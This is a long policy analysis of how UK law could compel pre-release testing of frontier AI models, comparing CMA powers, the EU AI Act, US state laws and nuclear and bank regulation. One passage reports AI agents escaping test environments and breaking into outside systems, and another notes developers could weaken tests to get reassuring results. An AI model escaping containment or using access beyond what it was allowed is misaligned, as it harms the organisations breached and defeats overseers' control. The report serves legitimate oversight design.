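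Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026) made the opposite complaint, that some of the draft requirements would have disproportionate effects on users, businesses and Google's ability to innovate and invest in the UK. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, saw merit in the regime itself and called the Act's rigorous proportionality test a "comparative advantage", but it warned the CMA against freezing innovation to prevent speculative harms.

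The CMA defends its approach mainly as flexible. It imposed the publisher requirement two weeks after Google announced new AI features for Search. Cardell said at the time that the CMA had designed the requirement to respond to what Google does "now and in the future". In September, the CMA rewrote the choice screen proposal to allow for AI assistants. A legislature would probably have taken much longer.

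But the CMA rewrote the choice screen rule before imposing it, and it has not yet changed a rule already in force. The rewrite also delayed the rule. If the CMA decides in December, the rule will have taken about 11 months from the first draft, compared with four to five for the other three. Waiting for a better choice screen does limited damage, because people can already change their search engine. A regulator in charge of AI testing should usually impose an adequate rule first and improve it afterwards.

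### Political pressure

Ministers replaced the CMA's chair in January 2025, just as the regime was starting and a week after the CMA opened the search case. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, took over from Marcus Bokkerink. Ministers presented the change as part of a drive to make regulators support economic growth. Gurr was still chair in September 2026, when he gave a speech that the CMA published as "Delivering predictable regulation in an unpredictable world".

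In 2025 ministers also issued a "strategic steer", a formal statement of the government's priorities for the CMA that stressed growth and investment. Bird & Bird's *UK Government launches consultation on reforms to competition regime* reports that the CMA has been working on the pace, predictability and proportionality of its decisions in line with the steer. On 20 January 2026 the government began consulting on wider reforms to competition law. Nothing so far suggests that these have changed the CMA's powers over designated firms.

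In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or digital markets rules, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. The threat was not aimed only at the UK, but every company that the CMA has designated or proposed to designate is American. The turnover thresholds make this likely, since few British technology companies meet them. A law on frontier AI would also fall mainly on American companies, which would expose the UK to the same pressure.

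It is hard to tell whether any of this changed a particular decision. The CMA accepted promises on app stores and dropped the independent audit, as one would expect from a regulator under pressure to be gentle. But its published reasons for dropping the audit concern cost and proportionality, and it had favoured negotiation from the start. It also strengthened the publisher rule after Google objected to the package and began a case against Microsoft after Trump's threat.

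The change of chair is the clearest warning for an AI regulator. The 2024 Act gives the CMA independent powers over individual firms, but ministers could still replace its chair when they wanted different priorities. If a future AI regulator had to order tests that the White House opposed, its chair would need better protection, such as a fixed term and dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity.

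## Checking compliance and punishing a breach

The CMA can order a company to test its own product and hand over the results. Section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* lets it send anyone a notice demanding information relevant to its digital markets work. The notice can require a company to generate new information, keep records it would otherwise throw away, vary its usual conduct towards some or all of its users, or perform "a specified demonstration or test".

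This power is the part of the Act closest to AI testing, and a new statute could copy much of it. But it is better suited to a search engine already in use than to an unreleased AI model.

### Ordering a test

In its guidance, the CMA says "information" includes data, code and algorithms, and that it could make a firm demonstrate how an algorithm works, or run field trials and report the results. An AI regulator with the same power could make a developer run its model against a simulated company network, with the safeguards off, and keep the full logs. It could also make the developer offer a new model to a small group of customers first and record attempts at misuse. Because a notice can go to anyone, the regulator could ask a cloud provider how much computing power a developer had rented, or ask an outside evaluator for results the developer had not disclosed.

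The developer would still run the test, because section 69 doesn't let the CMA's staff handle the product themselves. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could write weak prompts, allow the model only a few attempts or leave out the tools a capable attacker would use, and its report might still look complete. Someone independent would have to watch the test or repeat it.

Section 71 of the 2024 Act lets the CMA observe a firm, with access to its premises, equipment, services and people, but only after the firm has failed to comply with an information notice or to help an outside expert. This order is reasonable for a search engine, which the CMA can still inspect a month later. Under the same rule, an AI regulator would have to establish that a developer's results were missing, incomplete or inaccurate before its staff could observe a test, and by then the model might be on sale.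 A testing statute should give testers access from the start.

Before ordering a test, the CMA considers whether it would produce important evidence and whether it is feasible and proportionate. Feasibility includes having a clear method and clear measures of the outcome. Some of the most useful AI tests would do badly on feasibility. For example, an expert who spends two weeks looking for a way round a model's safeguards has no fixed method and may find nothing. The CMA also expects to discuss a draft notice with the firm first, which helps it avoid impossible demands. An AI regulator's draft should describe only the general kind of test, or the developer could prepare its model for the questions.

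### Managers and compliance reports

When the CMA sends an information notice to a designated firm, it can make the firm name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies. The CMA expects this manager to be a senior executive or an executive board member. If the firm ignores the notice or gives false information, and the manager has no reasonable excuse for failing to prevent it, the CMA can fine the manager as well as the firm.

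A designated firm must also nominate an officer for each conduct requirement. Under section 83 of the 2024 Act, this officer must be a senior manager, and is responsible for monitoring compliance, cooperating with the CMA and making sure the firm delivers its compliance reports. Each report sets out how far the officer thinks the firm has complied, how it has complied and how it intends to keep complying. The CMA chooses the form and frequency of the reports, can ask for other information about compliance, and can make the firm publish the reports.

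AISI would benefit most from having a named person to call when its access fails. The engineers it deals with may have no influence over a release date, but a senior manager facing a personal fine probably would.

Compliance reports would be less useful for frontier AI testing, because they contain the company's own assessment of its conduct and arrive at fixed intervals. A developer that reported every six months could release a model a week after one report and not have to account for it for almost six months. A testing statute should also require a report before each release.

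The CMA can fine the nominated officer for failing to prevent a missing or inadequate compliance report, but not for failing to prevent a breach of the conduct requirement itself. If an AI testing law used the same wording, an officer who reported truthfully and on time that the company had refused to let AISI test its model could not be fined. However, section 99 of the 2024 Act lets courts disqualify company directors over breaches of conduct requirements, which is a more serious threat to anyone who wants to run a British company.

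### Outside experts, security and staff

Section 79 gives outsiders the best access to a firm's product. The CMA can appoint a "skilled person" to report on anything relevant to its digital markets work, and can make the firm pay. It can instead make the firm appoint someone, but must approve the person and the terms in writing. In either case, the firm and its staff must give the skilled person whatever help the report reasonably requires, including access to equipment, services and information.

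This power doesn't depend on an earlier failure to comply, as the power to watch a test does. The CMA can use it during an SMS investigation, so an AI regulator with the same power could have experts examine a newcomer's model before deciding whether to designate the company.

The regulator could appoint AISI as the skilled person. The 2024 Act defines the term only as someone who appears to the CMA to have the necessary skills. AISI is part of a government department and has no separate legal identity, so a statute should name it to avoid a dispute over whether it can be appointed. Few other organisations could do the work, and a private evaluator that depends on developers for contracts may hesitate to report unfavourable findings about them.

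The Act has no rules for keeping a product secure during a test. Observing how Google Search ranks hotels does not let anyone steal it, but a copy of a frontier model's weights would be valuable to a rival company or a hostile state. A testing statute would have to specify where testers can run a model, who can hold its weights, what vetting the testers need, when they must delete their copies, and who pays if the model leaks. Without such rules, a developer could plausibly claim that it refused access because the arrangements were unsafe. That claim might succeed, because "reasonable excuse" is a defence to every penalty in sections 85 and 87.

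If the regulator is separate from AISI, it would also need enough experts of its own to assess AISI's findings and the developer's reply. Otherwise it would have to defer to one or the other.

Section 110 of the 2024 Act lets the CMA charge designated firms a levy to cover the cost of its digital markets work, except litigation. A similar levy could make frontier developers pay for their own regulation, although a public body might still struggle to match the salaries they offer.

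### From suspicion to an order

The CMA can open a conduct investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a firm has breached a conduct requirement. It must give the firm a notice and publish it as soon as reasonably practicable, so customers and investors soon learn of the suspicion. The CMA has six months to tell the firm whether it has found a breach, and can extend that deadline on the same terms as in a designation investigation. It can also close the case without a finding.

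If the CMA finds a breach, it can make an enforcement order to stop it, prevent another or deal with the damage. That would come too late for a model its developer plans to release next month. Section 32 of the 2024 Act therefore matters more for AI, because it lets the CMA make an interim enforcement order as soon as it has opened an investigation. The CMA must consider that it needs to act for one of these reasons:

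- to prevent significant damage to a particular person or group
- to prevent conduct that could make its later steps less effective
- to protect the public interest

The CMA must normally let the firm comment before it makes an order, but the Act sets no minimum time for this. It can skip this step if waiting would substantially reduce the order's effectiveness, as long as it hears the firm afterwards. The Board or one of its committees must decide on a final enforcement order, but the Board can leave interim orders to staff.

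All three grounds would apply to a developer that was about to release an untested model. An interim order could require the developer to give AISI access and to hold the release until AISI had finished testing. The order would only enforce the rule that testing comes before release. Banning a model because it had failed its tests would need the separate power discussed earlier.

Section 26, however, lets the CMA investigate only when it suspects that a firm "has breached" a requirement, and the CMA can't make an interim order without an investigation. If the only requirement were that AISI must test a model before release, a developer could refuse access until launch day without breaching it. The regulator would then have no grounds to act until the model was out. Each testing requirement should therefore set a date by which the developer must hand over the model.

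If a firm ignores an order, the CMA can ask a court under section 100 of the 2024 Act to make the firm, or its officers personally, comply. Disobeying the court risks contempt proceedings, which can end in prison. Section 100 covers interim and final enforcement orders and accepted commitments. It doesn't cover conduct requirements or information notices, so the CMA can't go directly to court when a firm breaches one of those.

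A firm that disagrees with a decision can ask the Competition Appeal Tribunal to review it on judicial review principles. The decision stays in force during the review unless the Tribunal orders otherwise. Appeals against penalties follow a separate route.

### Settling a case

The CMA can also settle an investigation under section 36 of the 2024 Act by accepting a commitment from the firm about the behaviour in question. It must first publish its proposal and consider responses, and it can accept only if the commitment would make it unnecessary to investigate that behaviour. The firm must then comply with the commitment, and the CMA can fine it or go to court if it doesn't. The CMA could not do either over the app store promises of 2026.

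In return, the CMA gives up the chance to find that the behaviour was a breach. It can't change the commitment without the firm's agreement, but it can reopen the case if circumstances change materially, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the firm has broken the terms or misled the CMA.

Commitments could help settle disputes about how to run a test. A developer worried about theft might offer AISI a secure room in its London office instead of a remote connection, which might suit AISI just as well. But commitments would be a bad way to settle whether a test happens at all, because a developer could release an untested model and promise to cooperate over the next one, leaving AISI with no results for the model people were using.

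The final offer mechanism in section 38 covers only payment terms. The CMA can use it if a designated firm has breached an enforcement order by failing to agree fair payment terms with another business, and the CMA could not satisfactorily deal with the breach in a reasonable time by other means. Each side submits the terms it considers fair, and the CMA has six months to choose one set and make it binding by order. It can't set terms in between, so both sides have a reason to submit moderate terms.

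The final offer mechanism would add little to AI testing. AISI and a developer might argue about who pays for the computing time, but their main disputes would be about access, timing and security. A regulator that can set those terms itself doesn't need to choose between two offers.

### What a breach can cost

The 2024 Act sets maximum penalties as a share of the worldwide turnover of the firm's whole group. Alphabet's 2024 turnover, for example, was about 11 times the Act's £25 billion threshold, or roughly £275 billion (£753 million a day).

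| Breach | Maximum fixed penalty | Maximum daily penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct requirement | 10% of turnover: £27.5 billion | None |
| Enforcement order (interim or final) or section 36 commitment | 10% of turnover: £27.5 billion | 5% of daily turnover: about £38 million |
| Information notice or another investigatory duty | 1% of turnover: £2.75 billion | 5% of daily turnover: about £38 million |
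| A named manager's failure to prevent certain breaches | £30,000 | £15,000 |

Suppose Google ignored an information notice, the CMA served a provisional penalty notice on 1 March, and Google complied on 31 March. The daily penalty could run for 30 days and reach about £1.1 billion. A fixed penalty of up to £2.75 billion could bring Google's total to almost £3.9 billion. The manager it had named could owe £480,000.

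These are upper limits, and the CMA has not yet announced a breach finding that would show how close to them it might go. It must take account of its published penalties policy, which needs the Secretary of State's approval. Ministers therefore have some influence over how severe the penalties are, even though the CMA decides each case. An AI statute could instead require the regulator only to consult ministers on the policy.

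The daily penalty is also weaker than it looks. At 5% of daily turnover, it takes 20 days to add up to one day's sales. Days before the provisional penalty notice don't count, so a firm builds up no daily penalty while the regulator prepares one. If a developer expected a new model to raise its sales by well over 5%, the daily penalty alone might not persuade it to wait. The fixed penalty is the main deterrent, and it's the only penalty available for breach of a conduct requirement itself.

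Some breaches of the investigatory duties are crimes. Anyone who destroys information that the CMA has demanded, or who knowingly or recklessly gives it false information, can go to prison for up to two years.

Section 101 also lets anyone who suffers loss because of a breach of a conduct requirement sue the firm, and a final CMA decision that a breach occurred binds the court. If a similar provision covered AI testing, a hospital hit by an attack that used an untested model could sue. But it would have to show that the breach caused its loss, which probably means proving that the missing test would have revealed the danger and that someone would have acted on the result.

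### Alder withholds its next model

Alder, the fictional developer of a closed model, cooperated with AISI in June 2028 and plans to release its next model on Wednesday 1 November. Its staff do not yet use the new model routinely. If they did, testing would have been required sooner. In its September review, the regulator added a deadline to Alder's notice, requiring Alder to give AISI access to the model by Monday 2 October. This leaves just enough time for 20 working days of testing. Alder refuses to give AISI access on 2 October.

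If the testing statute copied the 2024 Act's enforcement powers, a very fast regulator could follow this timetable. The times for the steps up to the court order are estimates, because the Act doesn't fix them.

| Day | Date | Step | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 October 2028 | Alder refuses access | It breaches the testing requirement |
| 1 | 3 October | The regulator opens an investigation and orders Alder to run some tests itself | Alder must preserve relevant records; the public learns of the case |
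| 4 | 6 October | Interim order | Alder must give access and hold the release |
| 7 | 9 October | Alder misses the deadline for its own test results | The regulator can demand to watch the tests |
| 8 | 10 October | Provisional penalty notice for ignoring the interim order | Daily penalties start to count |
| 14 | 16 October | Court order | Alder gives access or risks contempt |
| 30 | 1 November | Planned release | None, if Alder obeys the court |
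| 39 | 10 November | AISI finishes, if it got access on day 14 | Alder can reply to the findings and then release |
| 182 | 2 April 2029 | Deadline for the breach finding | A final enforcement order and a fine for the original breach can follow |
| 273 | 2 July 2029 | The same deadline with a three-month extension | The same |

The interim order is the first step that could stop the release, and the court order makes it enforceable. The other steps before 1 November can only put pressure on Alder. If its annual turnover were £20 billion, daily penalties could total at most about £60 million before the release date, roughly 26 hours of sales.

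Without an interim order, Alder could release its model on schedule and wait up to five months for the finding, or eight with the extension. An order at that stage would still be useful against Alder, which could take its model offline for testing, but it would achieve almost nothing against Birch, whose weights would already be published.

Alder could also offer its promise to cooperate next time as a commitment during October. Under section 33 of the 2024 Act, accepting a commitment about a suspected breach ends the interim order that deals with it, so the regulator would have to refuse the offer or at least keep the interim order in force while it consulted.

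Getting from a refusal to a court order in two weeks requires a regulator that has drafted its orders in advance and is willing to use them. The CMA has preferred discussion, which gives little reason to expect such speed. A testing statute could reduce this dependence on the regulator by barring designated developers from releasing a covered model until AISI has confirmed that testing is complete. If the statute also extended section 100 to cover this duty, the regulator could go to court as soon as a developer announced a release without that confirmation.

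### The benefits exemption

Alder might have another way out. Section 29 of the 2024 Act obliges the CMA to close an investigation if the firm satisfies it that the "countervailing benefits exemption" applies. The law then treats the firm as if it had not breached the requirement. The exemption has five conditions:

- the conduct benefits users or potential users of the designated activity
- those benefits outweigh any harm to competition that results from the breach
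- the benefits could not be achieved without the conduct
- the conduct is proportionate to the benefits
- the conduct does not eliminate or prevent effective competition

Parliament made the exemption somewhat easier to use while the Act was still a Bill. According to Bird & Bird's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumer Bill Passes* (2024), the conduct originally had to be "indispensable" to the benefits. The change may make little difference in practice.

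The exemption makes sense in competition law because the people harmed by a breach can also benefit from it. For example, Google might break a ranking rule to protect users from fraudulent websites, and those users would lose some choice but be safer.

This provision would produce absurd results for AI if it were copied word for word. Releasing a model early would benefit its users and might well increase competition. If someone used the model to attack a hospital, the patients' injuries would again not count, because they are not harm to competition. Alder would easily meet the conditions on competition and would have to argue only that the benefits depended on skipping the test. Most of the benefits would not depend on that, since users could have the same model 20 working days later, but Alder could still claim the benefit of earlier access.

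Changing the comparison to "harm to anyone in the UK" would include the patients, but the regulator still could not make the comparison, because it would be weighing known benefits against a danger that only the test could reveal. The developer would also know far more about its model than the regulator and would have refused to share what it knew, so it should not be able to rely on the lack of evidence it caused.

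Insisting on a full test would still do harm in some cases. If criminals found a way round the safeguards on a released model, Alder should be able to send out a repaired version that afternoon. A testing statute could let the regulator consent in advance, as the CMA can for conduct that would otherwise breach an enforcement order. The developer would have to ask, and the regulator could attach conditions, such as testing within five days. Together with the defence of reasonable excuse, this seems enough for the statute to omit the exemption.

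### How far a UK order reaches

Part 1 of the 2024 Act applies to people and companies outside the UK except where stated otherwise. Section 111 lets the CMA serve notices abroad on a designated firm, on a firm under investigation, and on anyone who carries on business in the UK. The CMA can demand information wherever the firm stores it. An AI regulator with these powers could lawfully order an American developer to hand over test results held in California.

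The 2024 Act gives the CMA no power to enter premises, inspect equipment or compel interviews outside the UK, and a skilled person has no right to see premises, equipment or staff there. The CMA can still use information and services provided from abroad, and its guidance gives the example of information on a remote server. With the same powers, AISI could demand a connection to a model running in a foreign data centre. But if the developer kept its most sensitive version on machines there with no outside connection, AISI would have no right to go and use them.

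The criminal offences have a similar limit. Under section 94 of the 2024 Act, a person who lies to the CMA from abroad commits an offence only if they are a UK national, habitually live in the UK or are a company incorporated there. If an AI testing law copied this provision, an American executive who sent AISI false test results from San Francisco could not be prosecuted under it, although the regulator could still fine the company. Google is more exposed to prosecution than its American rivals because its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London.

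The regulator could collect a fine from a developer's assets and income in the UK, but courts in other countries usually refuse to enforce a foreign government's penalties. Whether a company pays therefore depends largely on how much it would lose by leaving the UK. Google earns so much from UK search advertising that it could hardly leave. If Alder made 4% of its £20 billion turnover in the UK, its British sales would be £800 million a year. The maximum fixed fine of £2 billion would equal two and a half years of those sales, so Alder might close its British business and not pay the fine.

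A developer could avoid that choice by never offering a risky model in the UK. If the statute banned only the supply of untested models to British customers, keeping the model out would count as compliance. British companies would then lack a product their foreign competitors had, and the danger from attackers abroad would remain. A duty to submit every new model for testing, wherever the developer sells it, would legally cover this case, but the regulator could enforce it only against companies with other UK business worth protecting.

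Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, the model that AISI could not get access to, shows how difficult this could be. Under a statute like the 2024 Act, a regulator could have served an order on Anthropic, which does business in the UK. Anthropic might have argued that the White House's reported request to hold back new models was a reasonable excuse for not complying. The Act doesn't define "reasonable excuse", so a tribunal would have had to decide. Parliament could specify in advance that an informal request from a foreign government is never a reasonable excuse. It could hardly apply that rule to a binding American legal order, because the company would then have to break the law in one country or the other.

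Cooperation between regulators would help more than stronger penalties. Part 5 of the 2024 Act allows the CMA to use its investigatory powers on behalf of overseas regulators that ask for help. An AI statute could let the regulator and AISI do the same for foreign testing bodies, in the hope that they would share test results for models the UK could not reach. The American government would have to agree to share them.

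## How uniform duties handle testing

The EU and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) regulate frontier AI mainly through uniform duties and leave each developer to work out most of the detail.

### Which models the EU law covers

The testing duties in the EU's AI Act apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to do serious harm across the EU. A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to *Article 51* in the European Commission's online copy of the current law. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

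The power to designate matters because some very good models fall below the compute threshold. A common rule of thumb puts training compute, in operations, at six times the number of parameters (the numbers a model learns) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

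A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. This process resembles the automatic designation suggested earlier for a UK statute, and it avoids an equivalent of the CMA's nine-month investigation. The Commission can change the threshold as technology improves, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page says the figure is under review.

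### What the EU makes developers test

The main duty is in Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

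The article doesn't name any tests. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

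Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework covering four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines tiers of capability and decides how much risk it would accept. It then tests the model against those tiers and reports the results to the Commission by the time it releases the model.

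The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer therefore can't choose an easy test just because it costs less. But the developer is still the first to judge what the state of the art is.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group on AI risk, signatories must give them adequate access, for example to the model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers can forgo outside evaluation if their model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could apply often, because so few organisations are able to do the work.

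### The Commission's powers and how it has used them

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For Alder, the fictional developer with turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £600 million, compared with £2 billion for breaching a conduct requirement under the UK's 2024 Act.

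The AI Office's power to evaluate models is the one most worth copying in a British testing law. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can examine a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that the draft procedural rules also covered model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. To check compliance, the AI Office must first request information, and it can evaluate the model only if the answers are insufficient. The CMA must follow a similar order before it can watch a test.

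So far the Commission has asked questions, sending its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which can't be right, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

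Many of the requests concerned copyright and training data. According to Nemko Digital, the safety requests covered how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and what they do about the evaluators' recommendations. These are sensible questions for a regulator checking whether the testing duty is working, although the companies supply the answers.

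In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic later reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. On 11 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control. He added that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

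On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. In an interview in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to account for every time a model breached containment and explain what they had changed since.

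In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. That seems premature, since Virkkunen still spoke in November of opening investigations as something the Commission could do. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted in October that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction, and the Commission's November announcements did not report any either.

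It's also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act does apply once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Even if the official is right, the duty would begin only after the escape. A UK statute that covered the development and internal use of models would avoid this dispute.

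The Commission may also struggle to check the answers it gets. Before the enforcement powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It has since gained a scientific panel of 60 experts, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that it is building secure environments to test models itself. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), complained that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Britain has roughly the opposite problem, because AISI already has testing staff but no legal powers.

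### California, New York and Illinois

The American laws require less testing and more publication. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. But most of its duties fall only on "large frontier developers", whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds cover the big American developers without needing a market power test like the CMA's. Mistral and DeepSeek probably fall outside the main duties.

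A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must explain how the developer sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and secures its unreleased models. The developer must follow the framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, including how far outside assessors were involved.

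SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses only internally, while it is unclear whether the EU's rules do. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from such use, every three months by default.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. It keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law does, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

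| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million |
| Testing duty | Evaluate the model to the state of the art | Follow the developer's own published framework | Follow the developer's own published framework |
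| Reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. Alder would earn $1 million in about 20 minutes. Bad publicity, or a customer's lawyers finding a false statement in a published report, would probably worry it more.

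Illinois' SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring independent annual audits from 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors have to check. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, a company could get a clean report by following a framework that commits it to very little. An annual audit could also come months after a model's release, so it can't replace testing before release.

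### Who decides what to test

Suppose Alder and Birch, the fictional developers from the earlier example, both came under SB 53. In its framework, Alder might commit to a month of simulated attacks on a company network. Birch might commit to a short written test of the model's knowledge of hacking, without trying to retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the tests, so both could comply by describing their methods honestly and following them.

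A uniform duty can therefore produce very different tests, as a set of conduct requirements would. Under a uniform duty, each developer chooses its own tests, whereas under a conduct requirement the regulator chooses them and has to give its reasons. Developers can copy a common outline without agreeing on much. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an example framework that anyone can reuse, with headings for risk tiers, evaluation standards and outside evaluators. Two companies could adopt every heading and still define their risk tiers quite differently.

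A dispute over SB 53 in February 2026 depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI had written and could change. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cyber attacks. The group said that the framework promised safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the framework called for those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

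Google's offer to follow its own fairness policies, which the CMA rejected, had the same weakness. SB 53 addresses it only by requiring a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU goes further, because Birch's written test would probably fall short of the state of the art and the Commission could demand a better one. But the Commission doesn't have to approve a framework before the developer releases a model, so it might object only once people were using the model.

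### Testing conditions in a nuclear licence

British regulators have combined common and individual rules in other dangerous industries for decades. Nuclear power station operators need a site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, and every licence carries the same 36 standard conditions. Most require the operator to make and implement "adequate arrangements" for some purpose, such as training staff or handling an emergency, but let the operator propose what those arrangements should be.

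Condition 28 requires the operator to arrange regular examination, inspection, maintenance and testing of any plant that may affect safety, and to draw up a schedule for each plant. ONR can require the operator to submit any part of the arrangements or the schedule for approval. Once ONR has approved that part, the operator can't change it without ONR's agreement. Qualified people must carry out the tests, and if they find anything that might affect safety, the operator has to record, investigate and report it.

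Condition 30 adds a sanction other than a fine. When a schedule requires the operator to shut a reactor down for inspection, ONR can specify that the reactor must not restart without ONR's consent. The operator loses money every day the reactor is off, so it has a strong reason to finish the tests and hand over the results. The bar suggested earlier on releasing an untested model would work the same way.

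At the Hunterston B power station in Scotland, limits and inspections worked together. The graphite bricks in its reactor cores crack with age. The operator, EDF, had a safety case, a written argument that the plant was safe to run, which set an operating limit of 350 cracks. An inspection in March 2018 indicated that one reactor had more. EDF kept it shut while preparing a new safety case, and ONR let it restart only in August 2020, for about six months. EDF did the inspection and wrote the case, but it couldn't raise the limit on its own.

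The system has also failed. At Sellafield's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked about 83 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid for months before staff discovered it in April 2005. The liquid stayed inside a sealed cell and hurt nobody. The operator pleaded guilty to breaching three licence conditions, on operating instructions, safety equipment and leaks, and a court fined it £500,000. Staff should have found the leak much earlier, but they had not followed the operator's instructions. Approving a company's arrangements does little good unless somebody also checks that staff follow them.

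We have no good way to measure how many accidents the licence conditions have prevented, because no comparable British reactors operate without them. The drawbacks are easier to see. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government review led by John Fingleton, concluded in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become too complex and too cautious, and that this had made power stations slower and more expensive to build. Some of the delay and expense came from overlapping regulators and planning rules rather than the licence, but an AI regulator that approved every detail of every test could cause the same problems.

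The nuclear model would also be difficult to copy. Engineers could set a numerical limit for Hunterston because they understood fairly well how cracks affect a reactor core. Nobody has an equally well-founded number for how many simulated hospital networks a model may break into before it is too dangerous to release, so an AI regulator could approve a developer's testing methods with more confidence than the developer's pass mark.

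### Capital requirements for individual banks

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes far more of the requirements for individual firms itself. Its rulebook applies common rules to whole classes of firm, but section 55M of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 also lets it impose a requirement on a single firm. It can do so whenever it thinks this desirable to advance its objectives, even if the firm hasn't broken a rule.

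The best-known use concerns capital, which is mainly shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Under the common rule, a bank's capital must be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Each bank also writes an assessment of the risks that the common rule misses, such as heavy lending to one industry. The PRA reviews the assessment, forms its own view and sets an extra requirement for that bank, called Pillar 2A. A bank with risk-weighted assets of £50 billion needs at least £4 billion of capital under the common rule. If the PRA added 3%, the bank would need another £1.5 billion.

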